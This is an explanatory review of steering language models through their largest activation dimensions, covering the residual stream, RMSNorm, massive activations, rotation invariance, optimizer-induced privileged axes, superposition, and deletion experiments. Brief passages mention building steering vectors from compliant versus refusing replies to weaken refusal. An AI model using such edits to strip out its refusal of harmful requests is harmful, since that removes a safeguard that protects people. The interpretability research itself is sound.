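# Steering language models through their largest activation dimensions

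## Activations, outlier dimensions and steering vectors

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next word from them. In many models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. Activation steering is a family of techniques that change a model's behaviour by editing activations while the model runs, without changing its trained weights. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) of Yonsei University argued that the positions with the largest values have meanings people can recognise, and that steering works better when it edits only those positions than when it edits all of them.

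Showing that a few very large dimensions can serve as interpretable controls requires more than one kind of evidence. A model may fail without a dimension that carries no information about the text, such as one whose value is constant. Even when a dimension has a clear meaning, changing it may not be a useful way to steer the model.

### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each model uses a fixed list length, which is 2,304 in Gemma-2-2b-it, the small Google model that Roh and colleagues used for much of their work, and 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. An activation is one number in that list, for one token at one layer. A dimension is a fixed position in the list, such as number 334 of 2,304, and has a value for every token at every layer.

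The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output of the same length and adds it on, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*,

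H(i+1) = H(i) + F(i)[RMSNorm(H(i))],

where H(i) is the residual stream before block i and F(i) is what the block computes. After the last block the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Since everything here is addition, a number that an early block puts into the stream stays there until a later block cancels it. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks. Block 4 adds enormous values to a few dimensions, and block 62 adds roughly their negatives.

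RMSNorm, the other ingredient of the formula, divides a vector by its root-mean-square size before a block receives it:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖,

with d the number of dimensions and ‖h‖ the length of the vector. No entry of the result can exceed √d. The step has a side effect that matters for everything below, which is that one big entry shrinks all the others. Take four dimensions. The vector (1, −1, 1, 1) comes through unchanged. Replace the last entry by 100 and the block receives about (0.02, −0.02, 0.02, 2).

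We can picture the vector as a point in a space with one axis per dimension. A direction is any line through that space. Most directions run at an angle to all the axes, so a step along one of them changes many dimensions at once. Anisotropy means uneven use of the space, with a few directions holding most of the size or variance. Ordinary steering moves activations along a direction, however many axes that involves, whereas the Yonsei proposal concerns the axes themselves.

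In an attention block, each token distributes weights over itself and the tokens before it, and the weights must sum to one even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant. In many models, much of the weight goes to one token, usually the first, whatever the text is about. This token is called an attention sink. Very large activations tend to occur on the same tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain that after RMSNorm, a token with huge values in the same few dimensions becomes almost the same vector in every text, which gives attention a consistent target for weight that isn't needed elsewhere. But sinks can form without such large activations. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an extra normalisation at the end of each block, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of attention sinks barely changed (46.0% to 44.7%). *The Life Cycle of a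 Massive Activation* (2026) describes intervening on the gradients that flow through attention during training, which removed the large activations and also left the sinks in place.

### Four meanings of "large"

Papers use "large" to mean at least four things, and often cite results about one as if they were about another.

A **massive activation** is a single number whose size exceeds 100 and is around 1,000 times the median or more at its layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In Llama 2 7B they found at most four among some 40,000 activations. The largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. All of them were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Their values barely depend on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest one averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.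 The choice of first token also matters little. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary in first position, in seven models, and more than 98% acquired massive activations there.

**Outlier dimensions** have large values on many tokens, but papers define them differently. According to Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, a common rule is that a dimension's values must consistently lie more than three (or five) standard deviations from the mean. *BERT Busters* (2021) used the weights of the normalisation step instead of activations. Both of a dimension's weights had to lie three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied only the last layer. They ran 50,000 text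 fragments through eight models, ranked all activations by size, and counted a dimension as an outlier if its median activation fell in the top 1%. Each model had between 4 and 38 outliers, out of several thousand dimensions.

Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether outlier dimensions are the same ones that carry massive activations. They used an older threshold for outliers, which requires a size above 6.0 on more than 6% of tokens and in more than 25% of layers, for over 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which carried massive activations. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer, where their outlier dimensions are. But dimension 334 of Gemma-2-2b-it arguably fits both descriptions, since it takes the value 2,048 on the marker that opens a text and still reaches 147 on the word "biology" further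 along.

**High-variance directions** are those along which activations vary widely across tokens. A dimension can have large values but little variance. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) illustrates the difference with two hypothetical dimensions, one large but roughly constant across tokens, the other centred near zero but varying widely. In practice, size and variance often go together, because a dimension that is huge on one token and ordinary on the rest also has a large variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared how many principal components (the directions of greatest variance, taken in order) different models needed to account for 50 to 90% of the variance. One or two were enough in the middle layers of models with very large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where values reach about 8,000. Models like Llama-3-8B, whose activations peak at 30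 to 40, needed hundreds. Hämmerl and colleagues point out that a high-variance direction can also combine many dimensions, none of which is an outlier.

**The largest entries of a steering vector** usually belong to the dimensions whose average activation differs most between two sets of text, because the vector is usually one average minus the other. A dimension that averages 2,000 on both sets contributes nothing to such a vector. The entries are also very unequal in size. For refusal (declining harmful requests), *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that a small number of entries hold a disproportionate share of the vector's squared length.

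Suppose a model has four dimensions, and we want to steer it from an unwanted kind of text to a wanted one.

| Dimension | First token | Later tokens, wanted text | Later tokens, unwanted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 0 | swings between −20 and 20 | swings between −20 and 20 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A has the massive activation, and B is the outlier dimension. C varies most when the first token is excluded. D is the smallest of the four, but it is the only one that distinguishes the two kinds of text. Deleting A might break the model, but that wouldn't show whether A has a meaning. High variance doesn't identify the right dimension either. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) analysed an idealised case where the correct steering vector was known, and the direction of greatest variance was nearly perpendicular to it.

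In the Yonsei proposal, Roh and colleagues choose dimensions by their average size on texts from one subject and call them domain-critical dimensions. In the invented case, with texts of a hundred tokens, that rule would rank B first and A second, well ahead of D. The rule may work better in real models, where large dimensions are not perfectly constant. Whether the large dimensions are also the informative ones is an empirical question. On high-school biology questions, the top dimension averages 115, about a hundred times the overall average of 1.17. The tenth averages 11 and the hundredth 1.88. Roh and colleagues keep a hundred dimensions as candidates, so the "massive activations" in their subtitle describes only a handful of them.

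### How steering works

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made a steering vector from only two prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then multiplied the difference by a chosen number and added it to the residual stream while the model continued some other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model called the other person beautiful. With a vector for weddings added at the layer where it worked best, more than 90% of continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

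Most later work averages over many examples, because a single pair of prompts differs in all sorts of accidental ways. Let μ₊ be the average activation vector at some layer over examples of the wanted behaviour, and μ₋ the average over examples of the unwanted one. Then

v = μ₊ − μ₋ and h′ = h + α·v,

where h is the activation vector of the token being processed, h′ its edited version and α the steering strength. What goes into the averages depends on the aim. To raise exam scores, Roh and colleagues used questions the model had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong. To weaken refusal, they used compliant and refusing replies. *Selective Steering* (2026), which calls the difference of means the most established way to build a steering vector, also rescales v to length one. The Yonsei formula has no such step, so an α of 10 in one paper and an α of 10 in another can be pushes of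 very different force.

Here is the calculation in four dimensions. Say the wanted examples average (51, 2, 4, 0) and the unwanted ones (50, 2, 1, −1). The steering vector is

v = (1, 0, 3, 1).

Let the current token have h = (49, 1, 2, −1), and set α = 2. Whole-dimension steering, also called dense steering, adds 2v = (2, 0, 6, 2) and gives

h′ = (51, 1, 8, 1).

A mask m is a list of ones and zeros that says which dimensions the edit may touch. With ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the formula becomes

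h′ = h + α·(m ⊙ v).

A mask that keeps only the dimension with the largest activation, the first one, is m = (1, 0, 0, 0). The edit is then (2, 0, 0, 0), and h′ = (51, 1, 2, −1). Critical Dimension Steering (CDS) uses this principle to steer many domain-critical dimensions at once. Roh and colleagues report that it beat whole-dimension steering in 34 of 57 exam subjects. A mask that kept the largest entry of v instead would be m = (0, 0, 1, 0), giving h′ = (49, 1, 8, −1).

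Both masks keep one dimension out of four, but the resulting edits differ in size. The full edit has length 6.6, while keeping only the third dimension gives an edit of length 6 and keeping only the first gives one of length 2. At equal α, a masked edit is therefore never stronger than the full edit and can be much weaker, so a fair comparison has to try several strengths for each method.

RMSNorm widens the gap. Before any edit, the next block receives about (2.00, 0.04, 0.08, −0.04). Raising the first dimension from 49 to 51 leaves its normalised value at 2.00 and makes the other three about 4% smaller. Raising the third from 2 to 8 takes its normalised value from 0.08 to 0.32. This four-dimensional example exaggerates the effect, since in a real model one dimension rarely accounts for almost all of the vector's length. Still, the more a dimension dominates, the less a further increase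 changes its normalised value, and the more the edit works by rescaling the other dimensions. If steering through the largest dimensions works, this rescaling, rather than what those dimensions represent, could be part of the reason.

### Anisotropy, from defect to handle

Researchers first studied large dimensions as a nuisance. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in three early models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so evenly spread vectors would average about 0. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, which meant the word vectors all lay in a narrow cone. Ethayarajh found this surprising because an even spread had helped with older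 word vectors, which stay the same in every context.

*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reviews two proposed explanations for anisotropy. One is that rare tokens push all the vectors toward one side during training. The other is that the vectors drift together in a common direction, in which case subtracting their average nearly restores an even spread. Hämmerl and colleagues list remedies, including penalizing similarity between words during training, whitening (a transformation that gives every direction the same variance) and deleting the dominant components.

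Timkey and van Schijndel split cosine similarity into the contribution of each dimension and found that one to three dimensions often contributed most of it. In two layers of the XLNet model, a single dimension contributed more than 99%. When they set dimensions to zero one at a time, they found that the dimensions that dominated the similarity scores were not the ones that dominated the model's predictions. Putting all dimensions on a common scale brought the scores closer to human judgements of word similarity, which suggests that much of the supposed defect came from the similarity measure.

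*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) later found that making a model's representations more even during fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) worsened performance over a broad range of tasks, while making them less even improved it. *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (2024) still described the effect of anisotropy, or unevenness, on language understanding as unclear. Studies on the two sides were partly testing different things. Sentence-similarity tests often use the raw vectors, where one very large dimension distorts every comparison, whereas a model can learn to work around that dimension during fine-tuning. There is also some support for the older view that anisotropy is harmful. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) found that strong anisotropy in the last layer appears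 at about the time small models stop improving in training, though this is a correlation.

Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as constant biases that the model needs. Macocco and colleagues traced last-layer outlier dimensions to a tendency to predict frequent words such as "the". However, large spikes are avoidable. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models to have much smaller ones, and these models performed as well as ordinary models at language modelling.

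Roh and colleagues present their proposal as a break with earlier work, which they say treated extreme dimensions as artifacts to suppress or preserve. This slightly undersells that work. Macocco and colleagues had already identified a function for outlier dimensions, and *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) had already switched the language of a model's output by overwriting 400 dimensions. But those 400 were the dimensions with the largest difference between two averages. The new claim in 2026 is that activation size alone is enough to find the dimensions worth steering, without comparing wanted and unwanted text.

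## Theory: can a single dimension carry a meaning?

The Yonsei proposal steers along single axes, so it works only if some of the 2,304 axes on which Gemma-2-2b-it happens to store its activations line up with subjects such as biology or arithmetic. Meaningful directions that don't line up with an axis would not be enough.

There is good reason to expect a single dimension to carry a meaning inside a feed-forward block, because the block applies a nonlinear function to each of its internal numbers (neurons) separately. The residual stream has no such step. Blocks read from it by multiplying it by a matrix of weights and write to it by adding the output of another matrix, and a matrix can mix the dimensions in any way. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore argues that there is little reason to expect features, the separate properties of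 a text that a model keeps track of, to line up with the dimensions of the residual stream. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that transformers have special axes inside the attention and feed-forward branches, but not in the residual stream.

### Rotating a model without changing its output

The case against meaningful dimensions rests on a short piece of algebra. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which turns the axes and leaves all lengths and angles unchanged, so that RᵀR is the identity. Write a block as

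F(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x),

where x is the normalised residual stream, σ stands for whatever nonlinear work the block does, and the two W's are its input and output weights. We can build a second model from the first with four changes:

- each token's starting vector e becomes Re;
- each W_in becomes W_in Rᵀ;
- each W_out becomes R W_out;
- the final matrix U, which turns the last vector into scores for the next token, becomes U Rᵀ.

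The second model has Rh in its residual stream where the first has h. Rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm(Rh) = R · RMSNorm(h). The new input weights undo the rotation, because W_in RᵀR = W_in, and σ receives the same numbers as before. The new output weights restore the rotation, so the block adds RF to Rh and the total is R(h + F). The same happens in every later block, and at the end U RᵀRh = Uh. The two models therefore give the same scores for every text, even though their activations look very different. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this equivalence in *SliceGPT* and called it computational invariance.

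A two-dimensional example shows that rotating the activations and weights together can change which dimensions stand out without changing a block's output. Let h = (100, 5), and let a block read the stream with weights (1, 2), which gives 100 + 10 = 110. (We can leave out the normalisation because rotation doesn't change the length of h.) The rotation that sends (a, b) to (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b) turns the activations into (64, −77) and the weights into (2.2, 0.4), and the output is still 140.8 − 30.8 = 110. The first activation was twenty times the size of the second before the rotation, but the two are similar in size after it.

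Next, steer the original model by adding 5 to its first dimension. The block reads 115. To get the same result in the rotated model we have to add (3, −4), which changes both dimensions. In general,

R(h + α·(m ⊙ v)) = Rh + α·R(m ⊙ v),

and R(m ⊙ v) usually has no zeros in it even when the mask m keeps one dimension. For a model with 2,304 dimensions there are rotations whose entries are all +1/48 or −1/48. Under one of these, adding 48 to a single dimension is the same edit as adding or subtracting 1 in all 2,304. An edit can therefore be sparse on one set of axes and dense on another, with an identical effect on the text.

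Whole-dimension steering doesn't depend on the choice of axes. If we compute the steering vector from the rotated model's activations, we get Rv, and adding αRv to the rotated model has the same effect as adding αv to the original. Critical Dimension Steering, however, would choose different dimensions for its mask in the rotated model and so make a different edit. If it beats whole-dimension steering on the original model for reasons other than luck or tuning, the original axes must have some property that randomly chosen axes lack.

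Engineers use the rotation for quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Quantisation works badly when one number is far larger than its neighbours, because the range has to stretch to fit it. In *QuaRot*, Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) rotated Llama 2 models with matrices of the ±1/√d kind, which removed the outliers between blocks. This let them store Llama 2 70B with 4 bits per number and keep 99% of its performance on tasks it had no examples for. The small loss came from rounding, since the rotation alone leaves the output unchanged.

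This algebra holds only under certain conditions. The general form of RMSNorm, given in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), also multiplies each dimension by its own learned number, called a gain. Each gain belongs to a particular axis, so we have to multiply the gains into the next block's input weights before rotating. An older normalisation step, LayerNorm, subtracts the average over all dimensions, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. SliceGPT moves that subtraction into the weights too. In a test without such adjustments in *KroQuant* (2026), a random rotation changed the result of plain RMSNorm by at most 0.000002, while the error for LayerNorm was of order one.

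The symmetry is less complete for Gemma-2-2b-it, the model on which Roh and colleagues did most of their work, than for Llama 2. QuaRot assumes normalisation only before a block, but Gemma 2 also normalises each block's output, with gains in both places. We can't multiply an output gain into the block's last matrix, because a normalisation step comes between them. A rotated twin of Gemma-2-2b-it would need an extra matrix there, so it would no longer have the standard architecture.

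### Why trained models have special axes anyway

Rotation shows that the axes needn't be special, but in trained models they are. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) started from this mismatch in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. If a model used arbitrary axes, a large feature would be spread over all d of them, with about 1/√d of its size in each. Instead, very large values keep appearing in the same few dimensions. In a 200-million-parameter model at Anthropic, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer exceeded 6 at some point in the test text. Researchers call axes that differ from random ones in this way a privileged basis.

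Elhage and colleagues measured the effect using kurtosis, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for normally distributed numbers and is much higher when a few numbers are far larger than the rest. If every feature pointed in a random direction, the entries of an activation vector would be approximately normal and their kurtosis would be about 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

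They then looked for the cause by elimination. LayerNorm was one possible cause, but a model with rotation-invariant normalisation had tails at least as heavy. Rounding error was another, but rotating a trained model barely changed its test loss of about 3.02. Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations between the blocks and the residual stream. These models learned as well as an ordinary one, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The heavy tails reappeared on the blocks' own axes when all the blocks shared one rotation, but nearly vanished when each block had a different one. So the outliers come from many blocks working on the same axes, and the model can perform well without them.

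That left the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. Nearly all language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Every weight therefore gets a step of roughly similar size, however small its gradient. If two weights have gradients 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent (SGD) moves them in the ratio 100 to 1, while Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradients become about 7.1 and −7.0. Adam again takes steps of equal size along each axis, but on the original axes the combined step lies entirely along the first weight. SGD would make the same move on either set of axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that Adam performs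 worse after certain random rotations of the weights, but as well or better after others.

Elhage and colleagues only tentatively blamed Adam. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *From Attention to Activation* by training versions of GPT-2 with different optimizers, including their own OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam rotates the gradients, applies Adam's update rule to the rotated gradients, and rotates the resulting step back. The table gives their results for models with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

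| Optimizer | Average kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (the squared-gradient half of Adam) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

This is good evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes is one cause of outlier dimensions, but there are others. All five models used a normalisation with a single gain and a modified attention step in which a token's weights may sum to less than one. Kurtosis went back up to 323 when OrthoAdam was used with ordinary attention, and to 381 when it was used with a separate gain for each dimension. In a Llama-2-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone made almost no difference (169.5 against 170.0, leaving out the first token), but OrthoAdam and the modified attention together brought kurtosis down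 to 6.9. Commercial models have per-dimension gains and ordinary attention, so their outliers probably align with the axes for more than one reason. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) also identifies both Adam and the gains as things that can make axes special.

### From a special axis to a meaningful one

Adam gives the Yonsei proposal some support, because useful features may align with the axes if training treats them differently from other directions. But nothing in Adam's update rule refers to biology or arithmetic, and a dimension can stand out for its large activations without carrying a meaning.

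Kaul and colleagues hypothesise that outlier dimensions are a by-product of the optimizer and match no meaningful feature of the text, because the same dimensions are large for every input. This inference is weak, since a dimension can be large on every text and still carry information in how it varies around its usual value. *S2D* (2026) argues that the dominant directions in a model do encode meaning, but that their extreme magnitudes are mostly products of optimization. If so, large dimensions can be meaningful, but size is a poor basis for choosing which ones to steer unless Adam tends to inflate dimensions that were already useful, which nobody has shown.

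In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) notes that researchers have so far described the privileged basis only as a set of odd-looking coordinates, without explaining what they are for. He proposes a different candidate for the meaningful axis, the prediction direction, which is the row of the final matrix for the token the model is about to choose. He measured activations relative to this direction, and in all 18 models he tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, the variation between prompts was organised around it. The prediction direction was also nearly perpendicular to the directions of greatest variance, so a search for the largest variation would mostly miss it. But it changes with every predicted token, so it can't serve as a fixed control the way a numbered dimension could.

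A dimension's meaning may not survive retraining. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained copies of one architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If so, whatever dimension 334 represents in one copy may be spread over hundreds of dimensions in another, and steering vectors would need to be rotated before they could be used in a different copy. The evidence comes from small models, with up to 70 million parameters. The hypothesis is also in some tension with the Adam results, since strongly privileged axes would suggest that copies differ more by a reordering of axes than by an arbitrary rotation. Even if the hypothesis is right, a dimension could still have a meaning within one trained model, and a user may only want to steer that model.

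### More features than dimensions

Even if features tend to align with axes, there may be too many for each to have its own. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/48, or 0.02, in magnitude. A model can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, with slight interference, provided that only a few are active at once. This is called superposition.

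Suppose three features are spaced 120 degrees apart in two dimensions: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first dimension is −0.5 whether B or C is present, so we can't tell which from its value. The dimension is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Adding 1 to it strengthens A by 1 but also weakens B and C by 0.5 each. With 2,304 dimensions and features in random directions, adding 48 to one dimension would shift almost every feature in the model, typically by around 1 in either direction.

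Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to address this problem. These are small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Roh and colleagues avoid this extra training by using the dimensions as they are. They acknowledge that language models' representations are polysemantic, but say they aimed to find readable patterns useful for control, not to separate features as finely as possible.

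Superposition doesn't rule out readable dimensions. Features aren't necessarily placed at random, and a model might give one it uses constantly its own axis. But superposition does mean that we shouldn't expect a dimension to have a single meaning by default. Even if the words a dimension responds to most strongly all fit one theme, it may also respond more weakly to many other things, which an edit would disturb.

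### Deleting a large dimension rescales the rest

The most direct way to find out whether a dimension matters is to set it to zero and see what the model loses. For a very large dimension, RMSNorm complicates the result. The calculation that follows is a toy, not a published finding, though its numbers come from Roh and colleagues' averages for high-school biology. Let one dimension have the value 115 and the other 2,303 the value 1.17. The root-mean-square is

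√((115² + 2,303 × 1.17²) / 2,304) ≈ 2.67.

RMSNorm divides by the root-mean-square, 2.67, so each ordinary dimension reaches the next block as 1.17 / 2.67 ≈ 0.44. Setting the large dimension to zero lowers the root-mean-square to about 1.17, and each ordinary dimension then arrives as 1.00, about 2.3 times its previous value. Changing one dimension therefore changes all 2,304 inputs to the block. In an attention block, the score between two tokens is a product of two quantities computed from such inputs. If both tokens lose their large dimension, the part of the score that comes from the other dimensions grows about 5.2-fold, unless a further step in the model limits this growth.

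None of this depends on what the large dimension represents. The disturbance would be the same whether the dimension detected biology or was a constant.

The toy example overstates the effect, because real models have more than one large dimension. In the biology data, the fifth-largest averages 17. If we estimate the whole profile from the averages Roh and colleagues give for the top 5, 10, 50 and so on, the factor falls from 2.3 to about 1.7. It is probably even lower on most individual tokens, because they average each dimension over a question's tokens before taking its absolute value, which makes dimensions that switch between positive and negative look smaller than they are. Even a factor of 1.5 in every block would be a serious disturbance.

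A better test replaces the dimension's value with its average instead of zero. Fixing it at 115 keeps the divisor close to its original size and removes only the variation, which is where any information about the text would be. Deletion experiments that use zero remove the variation and change the divisor at the same time.

A rotated copy of the toy model computes the same function, but the 115 is spread over every dimension as ±2.4. Setting one of these values to zero would change the divisor by about 0.02%, so the copy has no dimension whose deletion would noticeably rescale the rest.

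In the original toy model, steering the large dimension from 115 to 125 would increase its normalised value by less than 2% and shrink all the others by nearly 7%.

### How concentrated a random direction already is

In a randomly chosen direction, the largest 10% of entries hold about 44% of the squared norm. Claims that a few dimensions account for most of a vector's effect often rest on a figure like this, which doesn't show that the vector is more concentrated than a random one.

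Elhage and colleagues describe the standard way to pick a random direction: draw every entry independently from a normal distribution, then rescale the vector to length one. From there the baseline is a calculation from the normal distribution, not a measurement from any paper. Keep the largest fraction p of the entries, ignoring sign, and let t be the cutoff, in standard deviations, that this fraction exceeds. The share of the squared length that they hold is

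p + 2t·φ(t),

where φ is the height of the normal curve. For the largest 10%, t = 1.645 and φ(t) = 0.103, so the share is 0.10 + 0.34 = 0.44.

| Largest entries kept | Share of squared length in a random direction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 25% | 72% |
| 55% | 95% |

Squaring exaggerates differences, so even moderately unequal entries produce lopsided shares. A steering vector is notably sparse only if its largest entries hold a share well above the figure in the table. The same test applies to any report that a few entries hold a disproportionate part of a vector, such as the report on refusal.

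The table applies when we choose entries by their size in the steering vector. Critical Dimension Steering chooses them by the size of the activations, so the baseline is lower. Roh and colleagues edited 13% of the dimensions in their refusal experiment. If activation size were unrelated to the steering vector, a mask over that many dimensions would keep about 13% of the vector's squared length, and the edit would be √0.13, or 36%, as long as the full one. A share of the squared length well above 13% would show that the dimensions with large activations are also the ones in which wanted and unwanted examples differ most.

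## Experiments that delete or freeze large dimensions

In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that deleting Llama 2's massive activations had the opposite effect from freezing them at their averages.

### Zero or average

The researchers ran each model up to the layer where massive activations first appear, overwrote those few activations once, and let the computation continue. They set the activations to zero in one version and to their averages over 100 sequences of text in the other. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on three collections of text and mean accuracy on five sets of questions.

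| Model and edit | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B, zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B, average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, unedited | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B, average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

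Zeroing four activations out of millions left the 7B model no better than chance, since guessing would score about 40% on these questions. Zeroing four median-sized activations did no harm. Freezing the massive activations at their averages did almost no harm, so the model wasn't using their small variations. In the 13B model they varied little anyway, and the largest averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. This is why Sun, Chen and colleagues call massive activations biases, like the b in y = wx + b.

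Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models, including Gemma-2-2B, the base version of the model that Roh and colleagues studied. Setting the massive activations to zero raised Gemma-2-2B's perplexity on WikiText from 8.05 to 101.73, while setting them to their averages left it at 8.05. The harm from zeros varied greatly between models, but in all 17 that had massive activations, using averages kept WikiText perplexity within 0.3% of the original.

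Part of this second result was guaranteed. No token attends to later ones, so the first token's activations depend only on that token. Owen and colleagues started these texts with the usual beginning-of-text marker, which makes the first token's activations identical in every text and equal to their own average. The experiment therefore tested only the massive activations on later tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues ran a more demanding test because they left the marker out, so their sequences began with different words.

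### How a constant can be vital

A massive activation that never changes carries no information about the text, but a model can still depend on it to limit the noise that attention takes in from irrelevant tokens. Suppose a token divides its attention among ten earlier tokens, none of them relevant. The first has a score of 5 and the other nine have scores of 0. Attention raises e to each score and divides by the total, so the first token gets 148/157, or 94%, and the others share 6%. If deleting the massive activations lowers the first token's score to 0, all ten tokens get 10% each. The other nine then supply 90% of what the token takes in, about sixteen times as much as before.

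The scores here are invented, but Sun, Chen and colleagues found the same arrangement in Llama 2 7B. They split the output of an attention block into the part that comes from tokens with massive activations and the part that comes from all other tokens. The first part was nearly identical for every receiving token and very similar across texts. They then trained a version of GPT-2 in which each attention head could attend to its own learned constant. This model had no massive activations and performed as well as the ordinary one. So the model needs a constant, and it stores one in the first token when the architecture doesn't provide another place for it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that attention sinks disappear in models with an explicit gate that can switch off an attention head's contribution.

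*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced the route more directly, by zeroing the weights through which attention reads the three dimensions with massive activations. This is cleaner than deleting the activations because it doesn't change the input to the normalisation step. It affected the sink, whereas zeroing the weights for three random dimensions did almost nothing. However, the sink's trained strength isn't necessarily the best one. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), removing the sink completely made performance worse, but weakening it moderately made performance better.

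Outlier dimensions in the last layer supply a different constant, a boost to the scores of common words that is about the same in every context. Macocco and colleagues zeroed 38 of the 5,120 last-layer dimensions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 49.9% to 32.2%. Zeroing equally many random dimensions never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Two of their eight models, one of them Gemma-2-9B, lost less than half a point when the outliers were zeroed. They didn't test fixing the outliers at their average values, but they addressed a similar question by computing how much the outliers add to each word's score. In Pythia-12B, the outliers add about 5 to the score of "the", and they add about as much when the right next word is "States", so the other dimensions have to overcome that boost. Favoring common words is a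 sensible default for a language model, and the model loses accuracy without it.

### Masking one dimension at a time

Roh and colleagues tested how much each dimension matters for answering exam questions. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects and four options per question. They drew 100 questions from each subject, using half to identify dimensions and half to evaluate them. They then set a single dimension to zero for every token at every layer after the input embedding, measured accuracy on the 50 evaluation questions, and repeated this for every dimension.

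Gemma-2-2b-it normally answers 56.53% of the questions correctly. Masking the most damaging dimension in each subject lowered its accuracy by 14.56 points on average. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell by 51.33 points, from 73.30% to 21.97%. Most dimensions had little effect. Roh and colleagues ranked Gemma's dimensions by damage within each subject, then averaged the change in accuracy at each rank across subjects. Only the top 12 ranks showed a loss of 4 points or more. At about 2,050 of the 2,304 ranks, accuracy changed by less than 2 points in either direction.

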